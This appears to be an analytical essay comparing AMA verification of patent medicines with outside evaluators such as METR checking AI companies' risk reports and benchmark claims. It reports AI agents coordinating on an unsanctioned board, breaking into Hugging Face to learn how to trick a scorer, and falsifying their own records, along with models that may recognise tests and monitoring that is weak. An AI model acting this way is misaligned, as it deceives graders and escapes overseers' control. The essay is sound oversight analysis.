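Medicine bought from a druggist might replace a visit to a physician, so the medicine makers in the Proprietary Association could easily reply to the AMA that physicians condemned home remedies because they wanted the patients' money. In the 1960s the National Health Federation, which campaigned for "freedom of choice" in medicine, took up this theme in its "National Congresses on Health Monopoly," held in the same cities and at the same times as the AMA's congresses on quackery. The federation's founder had an interest of his own, because a court had barred him from shipping several electronic healing devices. But others made the charge too. *History of Medicine* (2011), an article in the AMA's own ethics journal, notes that many authors think the association attacked rival schools of medicine to reduce competition.

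In *Regulating quack medicine*, Leeson, King and Fegley (2019) make the most detailed argument of this kind, about Victorian England. They call the English laws rent-seeking, which means using politics to earn more than competition would allow. Physicians then understood little about disease and prescribed opium for almost everything, so a grocer who sold tincture of opium was a close and often cheaper substitute for a physician or pharmacist. In 1868 Parliament gave these two professions the sole right to sell a list of poisons that included opium. It exempted patent medicines, but court rulings in the 1890s ended the exemption for those without a real patent.

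The best evidence for this view is that pharmacists opposed a law that would have protected the public but not their trade. An 1859 bill required labels on poisons and a record of each sale, but let grocers go on selling them. The pharmacists' society opposed it, and the government withdrew it. Pharmacists also rejected rules on how to store poisons in their own shops. After the 1890s rulings, some makers applied for real patents, which meant publishing their formulas. The professions fought these applications, even though they had complained about secrecy for decades.

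This argument is persuasive about pharmacists but much less so about physicians. In 1863 the General Medical Council, which registered English doctors, put forward a bill that would have made sellers keep a sworn statement of each medicine's contents for customers to see. Pharmacists defeated it. However, an official of the British Medical Association (BMA) urged the government to bring the prosecutions that led to the court rulings, and Leeson and colleagues count the BMA among the rent-seekers.

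The British Medical Association (BMA) also published its own analyses of patent medicines, in *Secret remedies, what they cost and what they contain* (1909) and a sequel in 1912. The BMA said it had chosen remedies whose sellers advertised boldly in magazines or pushed almanacs under people's front doors, and it arranged them by the complaint they were supposed to cure. This was mainly a work of reference, whereas the AMA's bureau answered letters and followed sellers for decades. If the BMA had only wanted to raise physicians' incomes, it would have had reasons both for and against publishing the book. The book might send some readers to a physician, but others could take the list of ingredients to a druggist instead.

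Published analyses partly answer the charge, because other people can repeat them. If a chemist reports that Antikamnia is 68 per cent acetanilid, the maker can hire another chemist to test a box, and the first chemist's motives won't affect the result. Anybody could also have sent Van Bysterveld a vial of sugar water. The Council's choice of targets also weakens the charge. *The Propaganda for Reform* explains in its preface that the association at first dealt almost entirely with drugs that its own members prescribed, because it thought the profession should reform itself first. An association that only wanted to drive out competitors would probably not have begun there. Physicians did gain a reputation for being scientific from the work, but they could keep it only if the analyses were right.

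Repeatable tests cannot show whether a verifier chose its targets fairly, though. Field told his interviewer that the profession supported licensing laws and left misconduct to local societies, but did not otherwise try to police its members' methods. Outsiders also could not check everything in the bureau's files by repeating a test. Skeptic magazine notes that physicians contributed a great deal to Cramp's collection, helped by the lack of limits on sharing patient information.

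Field also remembered a case in which the association disliked sound evidence. He had told a Senate committee that all aspirin was the same, whatever it cost. Bayer, which did not compete with physicians, protested and persuaded the AMA that aspirins differed, although the association had endorsed Field's view in a magazine article in the 1940s. An FDA official later told Field that the agency had tested a number of samples at about that time and all met the legal standard.

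### Chiropractic and the closure of the bureau

The charge of self-interest became much harder to answer in the 1960s. The decade began well for the bureau, with a national congress on quackery that the AMA and the FDA held in 1961 and that drew wide press coverage. Three more followed by 1968. But in 1963 the association set up a Committee on Quackery of five physicians, which soon concentrated on chiropractic, the treatment of disease by manipulating the spine. *The Unscientific Cult*, a pamphlet published under the name of the Department of Investigation, as the bureau was now called, said that chiropractors lacked the training to diagnose or treat disease.

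Chiropractors were licensed in most states and competed with physicians for patients. According to *Wilk v. AMA 25 Years Later*, an article on a chiropractic website, a federal judge found that by September 1963 the AMA's goal was "the complete elimination of the chiropractic profession". The department could have tested chiropractors' diagnoses with decoy patients, much as it had tested Van Bysterveld with decoy vials. Trying to eliminate a whole profession was different from testing its claims, and no laboratory result could show that the association's motives were proper.

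The department closed in 1975. Field, who gave the fullest account of its decline, blamed the campaign against chiropractic. A new manager, Doyl Taylor, arrived in about 1962 and made the campaign his main activity. It led to much litigation, which the association's management had always disliked, and the department's other work slowed. Field had reason to blame the campaign, since Taylor had displaced him as director, and Field retired two years before the department closed. The best-known chiropractors' suit, *Wilk v. AMA*, began only in 1976, so it cannot have caused the closure, though earlier suits may have contributed.

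The department was probably also easier to give up because the 1962 drug law had given the government part of the job that Cramp thought it should do, and because the department had no good way to show that its work helped. Even Field, after 25 years there, called it "a hard question to answer" whether teaching the public to be sceptical had been worth the effort.

The files went to the AMA's library. In 1982 Field said that anyone who wanted to study them would have to satisfy the association's general counsel.

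## Outside evaluators with access inside AI companies

Evaluators need an AI developer to give them access before they can check its claims about unreleased models, training or monitoring, whereas the American Medical Association's chemists could buy samples of the medicines they tested. The evaluators usually sign an agreement about what they may publish. The nonprofit METR has published a series of such checks since 2025.

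Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. METR has mostly checked claims, since there are few agreed standards to apply. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra pointed out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that could be cleanly proved or disproved.

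### How a review runs

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put this risk at very low but not fully negligible for the company's models of that summer. It considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It also gave three general reasons for reassurance: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

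METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and let the team question staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also gave METR a draft review by one of its own teams and sample data from its alignment tests.

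METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One question was whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's, which is reassuring but limited evidence.

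The checklist did catch a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it responds. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for admitting bad behaviour may learn to continue the behaviour without admitting it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with access only to the public model could not have found this, and Anthropic apparently hadn't known it either.

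METR had to trust other answers that it could not directly verify, such as Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

The report and the review changed together over two months. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version listed 12, with three significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which was good for safety, but the public saw METR's verdict on a document that METR had helped to correct, and learned less about how well Anthropic had argued without help. METR handled this better the following spring, when it published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of a report and recommended that readers start with the review of the original.

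METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions, asking whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed the company's in secrecy, and whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that the company would look for leaked secrets and not change the conclusions.

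### How METR's verdict changed

METR has never concluded that the risk assessed in any of these Anthropic reports was high, but its opinion of the reports' arguments has become much worse.

| Date of review | Claim under review | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed; the evidence was mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed; several supporting claims were weak |
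| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The report did not adequately support this |
| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment, as of July 2026, is low | Best guess was to agree; the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research, as of July 2026, is low | Agreed; the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

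METR's main objection in 2025 was that Opus 4 might be misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) without this ever appearing in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, and thought Opus 4 was too limited to create a significant risk even if it were misaligned in this way.

For the March 2026 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which also saw five passages omitted from the public report (METR, 2026). This time METR doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since Opus 4.6 might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Despite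 its privileged access, METR was therefore relying partly on evidence that anyone could have observed, and that would not be available for an unreleased model.

A clean record also depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company found that one only in August, after it came across a set of transcripts it had missed while gathering material for METR.

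This does not contradict METR's March statement, which was about public use, not tests. Still, an Opus 4.6 incident had already happened by then, and no one at Anthropic or METR seems to have known. In 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, to make any claim of having found nothing worrying more convincing. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

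The May review covered a separate danger, that models might speed up research and development (R&D) in ways that led to catastrophe. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In October 2026, METR returned to misalignment with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would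 detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The five verdicts concern different risks and increasingly capable models, and METR did not have the same access each time, so they do not by themselves show a steady decline in Anthropic's work. In 2025 METR had a checklist, written answers and an interview, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic may have had evidence that would have satisfied them, but a risk report is supposed to set out the company's case, so any such evidence belonged in the report.

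### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the case for it

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why METR accepted its conclusion while finding the argument so inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case on misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. METR's reason for agreeing was closest to the claim about capabilities. A reader who accepts that claim can doubt most of the others and still think that the July models were not very dangerous.

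A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and q the chance that it would succeed in causing a catastrophe if it had one. The risk is p × q. If q is one in 10,000, the risk cannot exceed one in 10,000 even if the model certainly has such a goal, so the evaluator needs no evidence about the model's goals. If a later model is much more capable and q rises to one in five, somebody would have to show that p is no more than one in 2,000 to keep the risk at one in 10,000. In October, METR essentially complained that Anthropic could not yet show anything of that kind with confidence.

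Van Bysterveld's patients were in a similar position. He might have correctly diagnosed a patient who had a weak back, but his examination was worthless, because he also diagnosed a weak back from a vial of dyed water. If a company's methods would produce a verdict of "low risk" even when the risk was higher, readers learn little from the verdict, even if it is true.

METR's agreement can therefore go out of date quickly, because it depends on limits that each new model may remove. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. "METR agrees risk is low" was an accurate summary in both October 2025 and November 2026,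 but it left out nearly everything that had changed between them.

### Four companies in one assessment

When outside evaluators review a single company's report, the company decides what to argue and when. In early 2026, METR instead assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers how each company used AI internally from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not the company was about to release a model.

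Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the confidential facts it wanted to publish, and then wrote the public report.

The main question was whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To learn about means, it gave agents open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to METR's June progress report (2026). Agents could also recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take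 people weeks. To learn about motive, METR collected real incidents and rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

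The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR acknowledged other concessions. Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the release of its own information, so readers cannot tell whether more than the four participating companies started. Companies could remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response.

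METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report therefore gives little help to a business choosing between Google and OpenAI. The AMA's Council, by contrast, printed the acetanilid content of Antikamnia beside that of Phenalgin and Orangeine, so physicians could compare them. METR said that it stood by its conclusions, but that its work relied on good relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement calls.

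### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like this gives evaluators a record of what models did without anyone staging it, which a risk report cannot provide. It also tests whether outsiders can establish the facts afterwards.

OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices for six days over three visits: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack.

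The investigators added most on the agents' motive. According to a summary of OpenAI's first account by The Decoder, a technology news site, the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scorer into passing them. They also assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built such a check. The motive matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents were stealing answers might just secure the answers, which would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive whatever is grading them.

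The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators' data also missed a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified parts of its own record, though only on a small scale. Chemists who analysed patent medicines such as Peruna did not have to worry that the product they were testing had altered their records.

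OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back to answer their questions about how it had built the data sets, and then again to supply a fuller collection of transcripts. On the last visit the investigators learned that a term they had taken for a phase of a project, which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name. The extra visits improved the report, and OpenAI deserves credit for offering them. They also show how much the quality of the evidence depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

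OpenAI also set the scope by choosing the dates and agreeing on seven questions for the team to answer. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. The team could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it or whether the remedies would work, which are probably the questions Hugging Face would most like answered.

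OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it had considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Readers can reasonably trust what the report says about the agents, but a less diplomatic investigator might have been more critical of the company.

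The Decoder reported that METR had already been urging companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that this is worth doing, though it would be more useful if investigators could follow the evidence beyond the dates the company chose.

### How much assurance these checks give

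Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a limited audit from a thorough one. The levels rise with the auditor's access, the length and breadth of the work, and how little the auditor relies on the company's word. They do not measure how safe the company is, so an auditor working at a high assurance level could report with great confidence that a company is dangerous.

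| Level | Kind of audit | Closest work by METR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited check of particular systems, with some non-public information and considerable reliance on the company's statements | The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026, and the Hugging Face inquiry |
| 2 | A broader check that also covers the organisation, with more access and less reliance on its statements | Parts of the Frontier Risk Report and the November 2026 assessment |
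| 3 | Deep access over a long period, with much more independent checking of the evidence | None |
| 4 | Continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | None |

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR did not assign its own reviews to these levels, and some are hard to place. The October 2025 review fits level 1 well, since METR questioned the company's answers but could verify few of them. The October 2026 review is at the bottom of level 1 or perhaps below it, because the reviewers saw only a document that Anthropic had written. The Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies and included METR's own tests of internal models, which suggests level 2, but it was hardly an audit in the ordinary sense because companies could withdraw silently.

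None of this work comes near level 4. METR was right to look for misrepresentation in 2025, when it checked Anthropic's answers against an employee's account. But a company determined to deceive METR would have had little trouble getting past a single interview with a volunteer.

### Access that a company can limit or end

Anthropic changed its terms on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, reported that the company could not veto their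 conclusions. The older agreement still governed the misalignment review that appeared five days later. It allowed Anthropic to block publication entirely, but Anthropic let the review be published without redactions.

The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, would help competitors. An evaluator with confidential access can read it all and give the public a reasoned conclusion. METR's record supports this argument fairly well. METR exposed the mistaken answer about training pressure by asking questions, and the fourth cybersecurity incident came to light because Anthropic was gathering transcripts to show METR. The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face were in transcripts that only OpenAI had. Nobody could have learned any of this by questioning a public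 chatbot.

But readers may learn less when evaluators get more access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was METR's first assessment with high access and concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is far better than removing evidence without telling readers. Yet METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Outside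 experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they could not examine it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. The essay appeared a month before the new terms, in response to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators in the company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff and was not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

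Gyges is right about authority, and losing the veto did not change this. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. No one with power over Anthropic had insisted on a review, either. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's trust, which helps oversee it, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

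METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, even though Anthropic could have stopped the review from appearing. An evaluator that had come to serve Anthropic would be unlikely to do that, so the charge that METR is no meaningful check at all goes too far. Findings that never reached the public are harder to assess. An evaluator who fears losing access may soften a sentence without being asked, and METR has said that such considerations affect its drafting.

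Cotra's objection would apply even if METR were perfectly independent. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, because other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what counts as good evidence. No outsider can repeat METR's November assessment the way a chemist could repeat the AMA's analyses. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

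## Independent tests of what models can do

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can test it without an invitation or a nondisclosure agreement. Most testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The percentages in launch posts are benchmark scores. These scores are AI's nearest equivalent to the AMA chemists' figures for acetanilid, because a second tester can check them by running the same tasks on the same model.

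Turning a claim such as "this model can repair software" into a number takes several decisions. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding benchmark, has 500 tasks based on problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and whether the rest of the program still works. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes. Someone has to pick the tasks, write the tests, decide what software to put around the model and choose which run to report. Any of these choices can change the score, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how.

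### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. The most common flaw was that the tests were too strict. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Tests in other tasks checked for features that the description had not requested.

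There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for real improvement.

Strict tests made models look less capable than they were, but leaked answers had the opposite effect. The projects are public, and many developers train models on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned in training roughly when the project introduced that parameter.

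OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns on each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could write out both when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same.

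A developer that drops a benchmark also avoids comparison with its rivals, so OpenAI's motives were partly self-interested. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model, along with prompts that others could try. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Models' scores on the full set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so they must have been passing many of the broken tasks. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and a model might also guess or remember what a strict test required. Some broken tasks therefore raised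 the score and others lowered it, and nobody could tell from the total which error was larger.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the goal by experimenting. Its maker, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and it scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with those people. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent in November 2026. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed a special set-up to reach that score. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

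The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal software, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses memory features the developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives full results for the version released in September, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
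|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had argued for the adapted set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, dropped its oldest part, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old record, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out such settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of score with GPT-6 Astra.

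The 70.3 per cent score is better for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with other models that also took the standard test. It also shows how well the model performs when it has to decide for itself what to write down. The 100 per cent score is closer to what a customer would get, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products. It supports the claim that the model and this software together can master unfamiliar games of this kind. It does not show that the model has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize did not claim that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent showed this either.

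ARC Prize's results table lists scores from the standard and adapted set-ups in the same column, which makes them easy to confuse. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent on the standard set-up, while GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent on the adapted one. On the standard set-up alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still an eightfold increase in two months.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, errs in the other direction by overstating the role of the harness, the software around a model. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's July experiment, although that experiment used public games that ARC Prize considers harder than the hidden ones. Most of the difference probably came from the newer model.

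The headline would be fairer if it described software written for one game. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's features were general ones it had built for its ordinary products. Their drawback for a verifier is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves between moves, whereas it can read the notes a model writes in the standard set-up.

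### The best of 27 tries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, compares models using people's votes rather than an answer key. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers were privately testing many unreleased variants on Arena and publishing only the score of the model they finally chose.

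The researchers combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private models, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also competed on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

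Private testing can raise a score even if the variants are all equally good. A rating consists of a model's true level plus some noise, because Arena has only a limited number of votes. Over many tests the noise averages out to zero, but a developer who publishes the highest of several ratings is choosing the one with the luckiest noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent for each variant, then on average

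best rating − true level = m(n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and m(n) is the average value of the highest of n draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 27 variants, m(n) is almost exactly 2, so the published rating is on average about 2σ too high.

| Equally good variants tested | m(n) | Average excess if σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
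| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The 11 points come from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation is about 11. Four other models ranked between the copies on the leaderboard. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart with nine models between them.

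Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, although elsewhere it gave about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies noise of about 5 points by the formula above. But a model can join the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so it would then be about 8.5 points, and the best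 of 27 variants would be rated about 17 points too high. That is far less than 100, but enough to pass several rivals where the ratings are close together.

The two sides were also partly measuring different things. The simulation let the variants differ in real quality, so some of the gain came from finding a better model. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing, and it is one if the chosen variant is better for users in general, but the variant may only suit Arena's voters. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they would still reward a model tuned to please voters.

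Private tests can also give developers user requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that this benchmark had only 500 fixed questions and used an AI judge, so the result did not show what would happen with human voters.

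Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* calls a rating based on votes from anonymous testing preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. This rule is broader than the original promise, which covered only cases with more than ten variants, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. If Arena keeps counting the old votes, a model that had 3,000 before its release would need 3,000 more to halve the excess in its rating.

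Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. But Arena adopted neither the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score, nor their suggested limit of about three private variants at a time. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test ends.

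On benchmarks with fixed questions, picking the best of several related variants inflates the score less, because the variants tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. In one family of models, the correlation between the variants' scores was 0.46 when the researchers treated single questions as the unit of random variation and 0.92 when they used whole subjects. Correlation reduces the inflation by a factor equal to the square root of one minus the correlation, so the best of 27 scores would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high at 0.46 and 0.6 at 0.92. The random errors in the scores of Arena's variants are probably less correlated, since different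 people vote on different requests.

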